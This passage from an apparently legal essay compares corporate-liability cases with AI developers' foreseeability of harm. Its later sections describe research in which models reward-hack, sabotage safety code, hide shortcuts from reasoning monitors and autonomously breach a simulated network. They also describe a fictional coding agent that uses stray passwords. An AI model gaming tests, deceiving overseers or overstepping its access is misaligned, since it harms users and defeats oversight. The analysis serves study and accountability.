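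Several of the court's other rulings are relevant to products that their makers do not fully understand. Prosecutors did not have to show which substance was harmful, provided they could rule out every cause other than the spray. It was no defence that injuries were few compared with the number of cans sold, or that the authorities had for a time been satisfied with milder measures. Neither the cost of a recall nor the damage to the company's image justified refusing one, especially as leather sprays brought in only 6 to 8 percent of turnover. The court left open whether a company could refuse a recall that might ruin it if customers faced only slight harm.

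The court also distinguished between selling and failing to recall. Ten of the 38 later injuries came from cans that the company made or distributed after the meeting, so the managers had caused them by acting. The other 28 came from cans already in the shops. The managers were liable for those injuries because they had created the danger and then failed to remove it.

### A steelworks about to close

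Shortly after midnight on 6 December 2007, a steel strip at ThyssenKrupp's plant in Turin rubbed against the machinery and threw off sparks that set fire to oily paper on the floor. Workers came with hand-held extinguishers, but the flames burst a high-pressure hydraulic oil hose, and a cloud of burning oil spread twelve meters. Seven men died. Inspectors later found 116 irregularities at the plant.

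The company was closing the Turin works and moving its equipment to Terni. A fire destroyed another of the group's plants in June 2006, and the parent company made fire prevention a priority and set aside millions of euros for it. Its insurer's engineers recommended an automatic system to detect and extinguish fires on the Turin line. Harald Espenhahn, the chief executive of the Italian subsidiary, knew of the new policy and had attended a meeting about the money, but he postponed the investment, first to the next financial year and then until after the line had moved.

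In April 2011, a Turin court convicted Espenhahn of intentional homicide, finding that he had accepted the deaths, and sentenced him to sixteen and a half years. Five other executives received sentences ranging from ten years and ten months to thirteen and a half years for negligent homicide with foresight and related offenses. In 2013, an appeal court reduced Espenhahn's crime to conscious negligence and his sentence to ten years (Aimi 2017, *Si conclude definitivamente il processo ThyssenKrupp*). Italy's Supreme Court confirmed that classification in April 2014 but ordered a new calculation of the sentences. In 2016, it upheld the final sentences, which ranged from six years and eight months to nine years and eight months.

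The Corte di Cassazione's *Cassazione Penale, Sezioni Unite, 18 settembre 2014 n. 38343* (2014) explains why the court found no acceptance. The first court had held that Espenhahn accepted a *risk* of fatal accidents. The Supreme Court required acceptance of the *event*, meaning an accident with the significant features of the one that happened. To accept it, he had to picture it clearly, weigh it against his goal and decide to go ahead even if it happened.

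The evidence did not convince the court that Espenhahn had accepted the deaths. Small fires broke out regularly on the line, and workers put them out. The court thought he had made the grave mistake of believing they could go on doing so. The plant manager had the works cleaned up before each of Espenhahn's visits, so he saw better conditions than the workers did. The parent company was also campaigning hard against fire, and the judges saw no reason to think that a senior manager would knowingly defy that policy and accept another disaster like the one in 2006. They also found it artificial to say that he had accepted the deaths while his five colleagues, who took part in the same decisions, had only hoped that no one would die.

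The prosecutor made a strong argument in reply that Espenhahn had no factual basis for hope, because the most qualified workers had left, the fire equipment was run down and the emergency plan sent the remaining workers toward the flames. The prosecutor added that no one can accept only small fires, since small fires become large ones by spreading. The prosecutor also objected to Frank's test, which asks whether the defendant would have gone ahead if certain of the harm. Hardly any employer would, so under it acceptance could almost never be proved in workplace cases. The Corte di Cassazione answered that Frank's test is close to decisive when judges can apply it reliably, but that they must otherwise weigh all the evidence together. An unreasonable hope alone does not prove acceptance. In the Berlin racing case, by contrast, the driver's lack of any basis for his confidence counted heavily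 against him.

The argument from company policy deserves some suspicion. The parent company had told Espenhahn that fires were dangerous and had offered him money to prevent them. One could equally conclude that he understood the danger unusually well and gave something else priority. If judges always drew the charitable conclusion, an executive who disregarded the company's safety policy could still cite it in his defense.

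Espenhahn and the leather-spray directors both postponed an expensive step that would have reduced a known danger. The difference between the cases may be what had already happened. The directors knew that customers were going to hospital after ordinary use of the product, and the next injury would be much like the last. Espenhahn knew of a long series of fires that the workers had coped with. The Italian judges also required more proof of will than the German judges did, so it is uncertain how either case would have ended in the other country.

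The Italian judgments also distinguish intending to omit a safeguard from intending the consequences. All six executives were guilty of deliberately omitting a workplace precaution, the automatic fire system, even though none had accepted the deaths. They were not convicted of the aggravated form of that crime because the system could not have been ready before mid-2009, so its absence had not been shown to cause the disaster. ThyssenKrupp's subsidiary paid a €1 million fine under Italy's separate rules for companies and forfeited another €800,000.

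### Two verdicts on the Pinto

In May 1972, a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire. Its driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her passenger, thirteen-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived but was severely disfigured.

Ford rushed the design of the Pinto, which was to weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. The fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, facing exposed bolts, with nine or ten inches of crush space to absorb an impact. In Ford's own tests, impacts at 21 mph punctured the tank. According to the California Court of Appeal's decision in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a stronger rear structure, a smooth axle, a better bumper and more crush space would have cost $15.30 per car. These changes would have made the tank safe in a 34 to 38 mph rear impact by a car the size of the one that hit Gray,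 which was going somewhere between 28 and 37 mph.

Ford's engineers sent the test results up to the executives who approved production. Harley Copp, a former executive in charge of crash testing, testified that top management knew of the danger and the cheap remedies, and went ahead to save money. At a product review meeting in April 1971, managers discussed an engineers' report on how much Ford would save by postponing the changes. Ford built Gray's car that October. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, and the trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million. The appeal court upheld the reduced award and found ample evidence of conscious disregard, although it had to read the record in Grimshaw's favor because Ford was challenging the evidence behind the verdict.

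The best-known evidence against Ford is a memorandum that does not show why the company left the Pinto's fuel tank where it was. Ford wrote it for a federal regulator, about fuel leaks in rollovers across American cars and light trucks generally. *The Case of the Exploding Pinto* (Waters, 2017) repeats the common account of its figures, in which Ford valued a life at $200,000 and concluded that lawsuits over 180 deaths and 180 serious burns would cost less than an $11 change to each car. The crash tests and the April 1971 report are much better evidence of why Ford left the tank in place.

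In August 1978, a van hit a 1973 Pinto from behind in Indiana, and three teenage girls burned to death. Ford had announced a recall two months earlier. Prosecutor Michael Cosentino charged the company with reckless homicide, and a jury acquitted it in 1980. The jurors later indicated that they thought Ford was negligent but that its conduct did not meet the legal definition of reckless homicide.

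The Indiana jury had a much narrower question to answer than the California jury. According to Waters, the judge limited the issue of recklessness to the 41 days before the crash and to whether Ford had been too slow with the recall, which left the design decisions of the early 1970s outside the charge. The judge also excluded documents that Cosentino considered crucial, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Judge in Pinto crash case admits making key errors* reported during the trial. Ford could point to the van driver's poor record and the open alcohol containers in the van. Cosentino also had to prove his case beyond reasonable doubt, whereas Grimshaw's lawyers only had to show that their account was more likely than not. The maximum fine in Indiana was $30,000, less than a hundredth of the punitive damages Ford had to pay Grimshaw.

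Nobody asked the jury whether Ford's managers honestly believed the car was safe when they approved it, so the acquittal does not show that they did. The case also shows how much depends on which of a company's decisions prosecutors charge. The company may have made its worst decision years before the conduct in the charge, and by then it may have started to put things right.

### What California means by conscious disregard

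Grimshaw's punitive damages rested on a finding of malice under section 3294 of California's Civil Code. Ford argued that malice required an intent to harm a particular person. The California Court of Appeal disagreed and applied a definition the state Supreme Court had adopted in 1979. Under that definition, malice includes conscious disregard, which a defendant shows if he is aware of the probable dangerous consequences of his conduct and deliberately fails to avoid them.

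Ford also objected that the trial judge's instruction to the jury referred to disregarding "possible" results. Ford argued that this wording would make nearly every design decision malicious, because a safer design is almost always available. The appeal judges agreed that the correct word was "probable". They let the verdict stand because Grimshaw's lawyers had argued that injury was virtually certain, not merely possible, and that management knew this from the tests.

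Any certainty that the Pinto would injure people can only have applied to all the Pintos on the road taken together, since most of them would never be in a serious rear-end crash. Every car maker has statistical knowledge of that kind, but Ford's managers also knew about a specific weakness and several cheap ways to remove it. Ford's objection to the word "possible" in the jury instructions would also help a modern developer, because a general awareness that training can go wrong is awareness of a possibility, and section 3294 of the California Civil Code requires more.

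*Grimshaw* would be harder to win today. The appeal court held that ordinary civil proof was enough, but in 1987 the legislature amended section 3294 to require clear and convincing evidence. It also required that conduct in conscious disregard be "despicable". Lawyers who cite the Pinto case against an AI company therefore need evidence that satisfies a stricter statute than the one Ford faced.

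### A jury's verdict on Autopilot

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the closest recent case, because it involved software that partly controlled a car. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot. When he dropped his phone and bent down to find it, the car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

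Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, who had overridden the car's automatic cruise control by keeping his foot on the accelerator. McGee accepted that he had been careless. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla knew drivers trusted Autopilot too much and still let them use it on roads it had not designed the system for. In 2017, after an earlier death in Florida, federal accident investigators had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to suitable roads.

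On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami set compensatory damages at $129 million, held Tesla responsible for a third of that, about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

The verdict against Tesla shows that a jury can punish a manufacturer for its own choices even when it thinks the user was mostly to blame. It is weak evidence about whether Tesla accepted the harms. Florida allows punitive damages for gross negligence, which includes conduct so careless that it amounts to conscious disregard *or indifference* toward other people's safety. The jurors did not have to say which of these they found, or who at Tesla knew what. The verdict also does not bind other courts.

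### Whose knowledge counts

At ThyssenKrupp, prosecutors could name an executive who had made the decision, but often there is no such person. At Northmoor, the fictional company whose coding agent uses stray passwords, one engineer might know about this behavior. A colleague in sales might know that a particular customer leaves passwords to other companies' databases lying around, and a third employee might know that the customer has switched off the alarms. No one employee has enough information to know that an accident is likely, although together they do.

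Under section 3294, a corporation pays punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the wrong, approved it or had the guilty knowledge. Lower courts disagreed about who counts as a managing agent, and some included any supervisor who could hire and fire. The California Supreme Court addressed the disagreement in *White v. Ultramar* (1999), requiring substantial discretion over decisions that ultimately determine corporate policy. The manager in that case, who was in charge of eight convenience stores, met this stricter standard, so it can cover people below the boardroom. The head of a team that decides which test failures block a model's release might well qualify too.

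Two engineers in *Grimshaw* knew about the problem with the Pinto's fuel tank and told Copp they were powerless to change it. Ford argued that their knowledge didn't count because they weren't managers. The California Court of Appeal replied that the engineers had either asked management for a new design or known that asking was useless, and that managers had made the decision in both cases. A frustrated engineer's testimony can therefore help show what managers wanted, but it can't replace proof that the managers knew about the problem.

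American federal courts have sometimes gone further and combined what different employees knew. In the early 1980s, a customer of the Bank of New England repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several smaller checks at once. The bank failed to report the withdrawals, as federal law required. The trial judge told the jury that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rules, the bank knew all of them. An appeals court approved this in 1987, because a company could otherwise escape liability by dividing its work into small enough pieces.

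Critics say people read too much into the case. The crime also required wilfulness, and for that the appeal judges relied on evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties, rather than adding together what employees innocently knew. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in 1997 that courts had not really used employees' combined knowledge to establish a guilty state of mind that no employee had. In 2010 a federal appeal court in Washington, D.C., refused to let the government combine employees' knowledge to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims.

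The critics have the better argument about acceptance. Facts known to different people can be combined, but a person can only be reconciled to a danger, or trust that it will pass, if he has seen it. If no one at Northmoor had put the three facts together, no one there had accepted the accident, however careless the company was to keep them apart. The combined knowledge helps show what a competent company would have noticed, which is a question of negligence. It would become evidence of acceptance if managers had kept the facts apart on purpose.

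Dutch courts ask whether the company could control the conduct and accepted it. *AI and criminal law*, by the Dutch law firm Law & More, applies this test to AI. An operator can usually configure an AI system and switch it off, so control is easy to prove and the dispute is about acceptance. Prosecutors would look for the people who received the test report, approved the deployment and tolerated a known error rate. A director who only stood by can also be guilty if he was able and obliged to prevent the conduct and knowingly accepted a considerable chance of it.

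"Acceptance" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. A Dutch company can "accept" conduct by failing to take reasonable care to prevent it. That is enough to treat the conduct as the company's own, but it is closer to negligence than to *dolus eventualis*, and a prosecutor who charges an intentional crime must still prove intention. An older version of the Law & More article illustrates the confusion with a hypothetical company that flies delivery drones although it knows that their navigation has a 5 percent error rate in dense cities. When a drone injures someone, Law & More infers that the company accepted the possibility of harm, but then gives negligent injury as the crime. The example also omits how many navigation errors injure anyone. The same article reported that, as of 2025, Dutch courts had published no ruling on criminal liability for harm caused solely by an AI system's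 autonomous decision.

Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, a company can be guilty of an intentional or reckless crime if its board or a senior manager authorized the conduct, if its culture encouraged or tolerated the offense, or if it failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. Culture includes practices as well as written policies, so a company with written safety rules could still be guilty if its staff knew that release dates always came first. For negligence, the Code expressly allows courts to add together the conduct of many employees. Prosecutors have rarely used the culture provisions, and the Code covers federal offenses, not ordinary homicide, which is mostly a matter for the states.

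English courts traditionally convicted a company only if a particular senior person was guilty. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sailed from Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and 193 people died, prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter. The trial collapsed in 1990 because they could not show that any single senior person was guilty. Parliament has since created an offense of corporate manslaughter, based on how senior management organizes a company's work. In 2023 it also made companies liable for economic crimes by a wider group of senior managers. German prosecutors always need a guilty individual, but the judges in the leather-spray case made this easier to establish. They held that each director had to do everything he reasonably could to bring about a recall, and that he could not defend himself by saying that his colleagues would have outvoted him.

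Suppose that Northmoor's engineers knew about the passwords and none of its executives did. The approaches would lead to different results.

| Approach | Whose state of mind counts | Likely result for Northmoor |
|---|---|---|
| California punitive damages | An officer, director or managing agent | No award, unless one of the engineers had authority over policy |
| US collective knowledge | All employees, added together | The company knew the facts, but wilfulness needs separate proof |
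| Dutch control and acceptance | Those who could control the conduct, including through lack of care | The conduct may count as the company's, but an intentional crime needs more |
| Australian corporate culture | The board, senior managers or the company's actual practices | Possibly guilty, if the company tolerated such offenses |
| Traditional English rule | One senior person with a guilty mind | Not guilty |

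If a company is held responsible only when someone senior knew of the danger, executives have a reason not to read reports. The doctrine of wilful blindness weakens that incentive, but only when they already suspect the truth. Sociologists Matthew Lee and David Ermann, whose work Waters summarizes, raise a deeper problem by arguing that nobody at Ford consciously decided to sell an unsafe car and that the Pinto resulted from the routines of the company and its industry. Copp's testimony is hard to reconcile with their account of Ford. Their argument is still sound as a general warning, because an organization can produce a dangerous product through many small approvals without anyone who gives them feeling that they are deciding to endanger people.

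### What carries over to AI

The leather-spray directors' main excuse was that nobody knew why the product was harmful. AI developers often have the same problem, since they can see that a model uses stray passwords but can't identify what in its weights causes this. The Bundesgerichtshof did not let the directors wait for an explanation while people were getting hurt, and there seems to be no reason to give developers longer. Law & More goes further, suggesting that deploying an unexplainable system where it can do serious harm may itself mean accepting that risk. The Italian judges would reject this because a person can accept uncertainty about a system without accepting a particular accident.

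A developer that runs a model on its own servers also has more control over it than the spray company had over cans it had sold. It can restrict the model for every customer within hours, so each task the model performs after a warning is more like a can filled after the May meeting than one already in a shop. But if the developer has published the model's weights for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies, and whether it accepted the harms depends mostly on its decision to publish.

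The comparison between manufacturers and developers is weakest in the warnings they received. The spray company heard from people who were already in hospital. Ford ran its tests before anyone was hurt, but they measured the defect that later killed people, a tank that leaked when the car was hit from behind, and every Pinto had the same tank. A developer's records usually describe a model misbehaving in an artificial test, often under pressure the testers applied deliberately. The same model may behave differently with a customer, and the next version may behave differently again. One bad test result is therefore weaker evidence of future harm than a punctured tank was. But a developer that keeps the model running after several customers report similar real damage is in much the same position as the directors in May 1981.

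Harms from one model may also vary more than lung injuries from one spray. A finding of acceptance requires that the developer foresaw the kind of accident that happened. A general-purpose agent can fail in so many ways that this requirement may protect its developer from such a finding for most of them. The developer could still be found to have accepted the few kinds of failure that its own staff described in advance.

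Finally, Ford's engineers could calculate the exact cost of a remedy, such as the $15.30 package, and test whether it worked. A developer may have no comparable remedy. Retraining might remove a behavior or only make it rarer or harder to detect. A company that retrains its model and honestly misjudges the result looks careless at worst. It has less of an excuse if its executives rejected a simple remedy, such as making the agent ask before it uses a password, because customers would find it annoying.

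## What training experiments let a developer foresee

AI developers test their own models, just as Ford crashed Pintos and learned about their fuel tanks. But much of what developers know about misbehavior comes from published experiments in which researchers trained other models under controlled conditions. Lawyers can use this research to show what was foreseeable and, if the managers who approved a release had read it, what they actually foresaw.

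### Cheating that spread

In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing and catching fire. It outscored human players without finishing the race. From examples like this, developers could foresee that a model would exploit a badly designed score, but the damage they could foresee was a wasted training run.

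An Anthropic experiment from November 2025 made something worse foreseeable. MacDiarmid and colleagues, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, wanted to know what else a model picks up when it learns to cheat. They worked as follows:

1. They took a model that had so far learned only to predict text and gave it information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program stop and report success before the tests have run.
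2. They trained it by reward on programming tasks from Anthropic's own production training, choosing tasks on which they knew cheating would work.
3. They tested it in situations that had nothing to do with those tasks.

As the model learned to cheat, its behavior got worse elsewhere. It cooperated with fictional attackers, and it gave answers that looked obedient while its written reasoning described other aims. When the researchers had it work on the code of a safety research project, it sometimes tried to sabotage the project. The training tasks had not rewarded any of this. After ordinary safety training, which rewards good answers in conversation, the model behaved well in tests that resembled conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

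Preventing the cheating reduced the wider misbehavior, and so did more varied safety training. A third remedy, which researchers call inoculation prompting, was to state in the instructions for the training tasks that cheating was acceptable there. The model went on cheating, but the wider misbehavior largely disappeared. One explanation is that training on cheating makes forbidden behavior in general more likely only when the cheating is itself forbidden.

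The researchers had told the model how to cheat and had picked tasks where cheating was rewarded, so a court can't use their result to estimate how often this happens in ordinary training. The result does show that it can happen on tasks a leading developer uses. Before November 2025, a developer that found rewritten tests in its logs could reasonably have treated them as poor workmanship. A developer that knows of the experiment has reason to check whether the same model has become less trustworthy in other ways, and to test it while it works as an agent. Northmoor, the fictional seller of a coding agent, could not put much trust in reassuring results from chat tests.

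### Insecure code and violent answers

Developers and their customers often fine-tune a finished model, training it further on a small set of examples for a particular job. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on thousands of requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security hole. When they then asked the model about other things, some of its answers expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. The effect did not appear when they used secure code, or when the requests explained that the insecure code was for a class on computer security. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

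How often the misbehavior appeared depended on the questions. The rate was 20 percent on eight questions that the researchers had selected afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6 percent on 48 that they had fixed in advance. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) pointed out this gap and ran a much larger study to see how general the effect is. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and twelve open models from four families, once on insecure code and once on secure code, and ran each open model twice with different random settings. They then gave every model 240 unfinished sentences to complete.

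One prompt began, "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A version of the AI model DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code completed it with "end the friendship". The version trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun and making them beg for their life. Another AI model scored each completion from 0 to 10, and Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as affected only if the difference between its two versions' scores was statistically significant.

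GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the twelve open models showed it in both runs. A developer's lawyer could cite that result as proof that the effect is uncommon. The argument would be weaker for a company with a very large model, because both affected models had more than 200 billion parameters and the effect tended to grow with model size across the study (a correlation of 0.67).

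The study also found that models learned the task before the misbehavior. In one 40-step training run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93 percent of the skill by step 8 with no significant loss of alignment, and its behavior then deteriorated sharply. In five of the seven affected runs, the researchers could avoid the misbehavior entirely while keeping at least 90 percent of the skill. In the other two, avoiding it meant keeping only 75 and 87 percent.

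This finding can help either side in court. A developer that compares versions saved at different stages of training and sells one from before the deterioration has a factual basis for trusting it. But early stopping is the kind of easy precaution a plaintiff needs under Learned Hand's formula, which compares the burden of a precaution with the expected loss it avoids. The developer would find it hard to argue that the last few percent of performance on a narrow skill was worth the risk, especially if it never looked at the earlier versions.

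Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families, sizes and training methods, although its cause remains in dispute. Some researchers think fine-tuning strengthens a villainous persona that the model had already learned from earlier training text, others attribute the effect to the intent that the examples imply, and still others to properties of the training process. The article also reports that the measured rate shifts substantially when researchers rescore identical answers with a different judge or cut-off. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect considerably more brittle than earlier work had implied. Its experimenters at first thought that a handful of good examples could correct a misaligned model almost at once, but this result depended largely on the length of the answers in the training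 data and disappeared once they evened out the lengths.

This disagreement matters less for whether a harm was foreseeable than for how likely it looked to a particular developer. A reasonable developer can expect a danger even when nobody fully understands the conditions that produce it, as the leather-spray company could expect more lung injuries without knowing which ingredient caused them. But if something as minor as the length of an answer can change the outcome, a developer can't take a probability for its own model from someone else's experiment and has to run the test itself.

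Developers may even be able to get a warning before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's internal activity as it read the test questions, before any fine-tuning. They could predict from those recordings how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. If this becomes a routine check, developers will find it harder to claim surprise. For now it is a research result, and nobody could fault a company just for not using it.

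Developers can also foresee that the remedies may not fully work. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, inoculation prompting cut emergent misalignment in one OpenAI model from about 20 percent to about 3 percent, but targeted prompts could bring much of the behavior back. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) collects similar findings. Three mitigations that developers use in production lowered the rate of misbehavior, but the models still misbehaved in certain contexts, some of them entirely harmless. In a different setting, inoculation made two of six models more likely to comply with explicit requests for the behavior it was meant to prevent. A developer that applies such a remedy and sees a low rate on its old test questions has real grounds for trust, but if it follows this literature, it knows that the low rate is weaker evidence than it appears.

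### A penalty that taught silence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, or have another model read it, to catch misbehavior. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any product, that accidentally interfered with this monitoring. A penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

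Penalizing a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning can teach it to hide them. Suppose an attempt earns 1 point for passing the tests and loses half a point if the reasoning mentions a shortcut. An honest attempt that fails earns 0, a shortcut the model discusses openly earns 0.5, and a shortcut it takes without comment earns 1. Of these three, training most strengthens the unmentioned shortcut because it scores highest.

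Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reproduces Google's figures. During training, words associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the signs are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, talk of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention cheating less. But this is only one small run, and the measures are indirect.

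A manager at Northmoor who saw only the count of suspicious words would have thought, perhaps sincerely, that the problem was more than half solved. If she did not know of Google's result or others like it, she would have been careless at worst. If she knew the result and also knew that Northmoor's own penalty had affected the reasoning, her confidence would have had no basis, and baseless confidence counted heavily toward acceptance in the Berlin racing case. A company that trained on the reasoning *in order to* get cleaner logs would come close to wilful blindness, because it would have taken a deliberate step to avoid confirming what it suspected.

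*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Google itself looks better for having disclosed both that it knows of the danger and what precaution it takes. The publication is more awkward for competitors, who can no longer easily say that the effect was unknown.

### From never to always in one generation

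Capability surprises raise a different problem, since the developer may have tested for the dangerous skill and not found it. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published in December 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes an example. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, reviewed its design for security, and did not plant any vulnerabilities. It then had three OpenAI models try to break into the network without human help.

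GPT-5.6 Sol, the oldest of the three, never succeeded. GPT-6 Astra succeeded eleven times before an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth attempt (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026). A model had first completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April, according to AISI's December 2026 blog post on the result.

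Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the test network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The result therefore shows what the models can do, but not whether a customer using the public version could break into a real company.

Modest improvement at each step may explain a model's seemingly unforeseeable jump from never completing a network attack to always completing it. An attack is a long chain of steps, and one failure can end it. Suppose there are 20 steps and the model must succeed at every one, with the same independent chance each time. With an 85 percent chance per step, it completes the attack about 4 percent of the time (0.85²⁰). With a 99 percent chance, it completes the attack about 82 percent of the time. Real attacks are messier than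 this example, since a model can retry a failed step.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test of the same model's cyber skills, partly fits this picture. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 percent on single tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 100 percent on simulated network attacks, compared with Sol's 94, and 52 percent on evading detection, compared with Sol's 51. But Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, so a reader of its assessment would not necessarily have predicted AISI's result.

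A score of zero on a difficult test gives developers little basis for trusting the next model, particularly when scores on the component tasks are already high. It is also weak evidence about the current model if they made few attempts. A model that succeeds 22 percent of the time will fail twelve times in a row about once in twenty. A company with statisticians on its staff has less excuse for this kind of reasoning than Humphreys, the South African minibus driver who drew comfort from two safe crossings.

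A capability can also surprise the testers without surprising the developer. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A developer that has put this in writing can't defend itself by citing a government institute's surprise. But it has foreseen only a capability. Harm would also require a customer to get past the safeguards or the model to use the skill without being asked, and a court would have to examine what the developer expected about that too.

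### How much of the accident a developer must foresee

These experiments concern general kinds of misbehavior, but a court judges a specific accident. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) imagines a hospital that lets an autonomous agent schedule its operations. The agent wrongly moves a critical heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The developer argues that the error arose because the agent's planning interacted with the hospital's data in a way nobody could have anticipated. Whether this argument succeeds depends on how specifically the court describes the harm.

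| Description of the harm | Where it matters |
|---|---|
| An autonomous agent injures someone | Abungu would accept this as enough to establish a duty of care |
| A scheduling agent postpones an urgent operation and the patient dies | Juries compare harms at about this level, and German and Italian courts would probably look for acceptance here |
| This agent, working with this hospital's data, postpones this patient | The developer would argue for this level, and some US state courts might accept it |

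In American negligence law, foreseeability can come up three times. A judge may consider it when deciding whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care. A jury considers it when deciding whether the defendant was careless, and again when deciding whether the injury was too remote from the carelessness. States differ most on the question of duty. Courts in Oregon in effect presume that harm was foreseeable at this stage. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume it unless there are strong policy reasons against a duty. New York courts look closely at the facts of each case, and a judge there might dismiss the hospital claim before a jury hears it.

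Abungu wants courts in states like New York to treat any personal injury as foreseeable, for the purpose of establishing a duty, if it results from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent. He bases this on an idea from Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar, that engineers decide what to leave out of account when they design a system. Developers use enormous neural networks because they perform better than simpler models that people can understand. They also choose to train by reward, and so give up specifying what the model will do in every situation. Opacity and unpredictability therefore result from their decisions, and it would be unfair to let them use either as a defense.

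Developers might reply that everyone in the industry builds models this way, but Abungu correctly answers that courts have often found a whole industry's practice careless. His argument is weaker on alternatives. He suggests decision trees, rule-based systems and shallow networks, which he admits would be less accurate, and none of them could do what a modern coding agent does. To choose transparency, Northmoor would have had to go into a different business. Staying in this one was still a choice, but every developer of such agents has made it, so it can't show which of them were careless.

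His argument is much stronger for the smaller decisions within modern training, such as whether to let a penalty reach the written reasoning and whether to test a model as an agent as well as in conversation. In Google's accidental run, one misplaced penalty made a model harder to oversee, and Google could have avoided that without giving up neural networks. If a developer made its own model more opaque when it had an easy alternative, it seems right that the developer should not benefit from the opacity.

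The proposal is also limited to personal injury and excludes purely economic loss, so a company that lost money because Northmoor's agent deleted its records would gain nothing from it. It concerns only the duty of care, so the developer could still persuade a jury that it had designed and tested the agent carefully or that the injury was too remote. The tort scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object that making people pay for unforeseeable harm does not make them more careful, because nobody can guard against what they can't anticipate. Abungu concedes some of this, but replies that compensating victims matters too and that developers might respond with more transparent designs.

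Other civil lawyers reach similar conclusions in different ways. According to Abungu's summary, Gabriel Weil thinks that courts deciding whether an injury is too remote should ask whether the developer could reasonably have anticipated the general risk. Maarten Herbosch thinks existing negligence law can handle these cases if the *category* of harm was foreseeable, and that it needs only targeted refinement. In a 2024 report for the research organization RAND, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey conclude that developers already face considerable liability under existing law, especially if they neglect the industry's leading safety practices, though it is uncertain how courts will apply the old rules. Abungu differs from Weil and Herbosch mainly in wanting to reform the first stage, where a claim can fail before a jury sees the test logs.

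Skeptics draw the opposite conclusion from the same opacity. Yavar Bathaee asks how a reasonable person could foresee what a model will do if the people who built it cannot. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland add that nobody can know which precautions would be enough without being able to list the ways a system might cause harm. They also think the system's unforeseeable behavior may break the causal link between someone's mistake and the injury. Criminal lawyers including Giannini, Kwik and Sachoulidou have raised related doubts about criminal fault, where the stakes for the accused are higher and a prosecutor must prove what a particular person should have foreseen.

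Marta Bo, who writes about the criminal responsibility of people who program self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, argues that programmers' control begins during development and can extend to how the system behaves in use. Some risks may escape that control, but others are foreseeable, and programmers can be held responsible for those. Her approach is useful because it focuses on what people could have done at each stage rather than on whether AI in general is predictable.

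The experiments support Bo's view over Bathaee's on this point. Once Schreiber and Goldstein had published, a developer fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3.1 on similar code could predict that some of its answers to unrelated questions would be nasty, though not the words in which it would threaten a disloyal friend. Bathaee's question does not distinguish predicting the kind of answer from predicting its wording. It is still a good question about effects that nobody has yet discovered. A company that fine-tuned a model on insecure code in 2024 could fairly say that it had no reason to expect violent answers, and a court should not hold the 2025 experiments against it.

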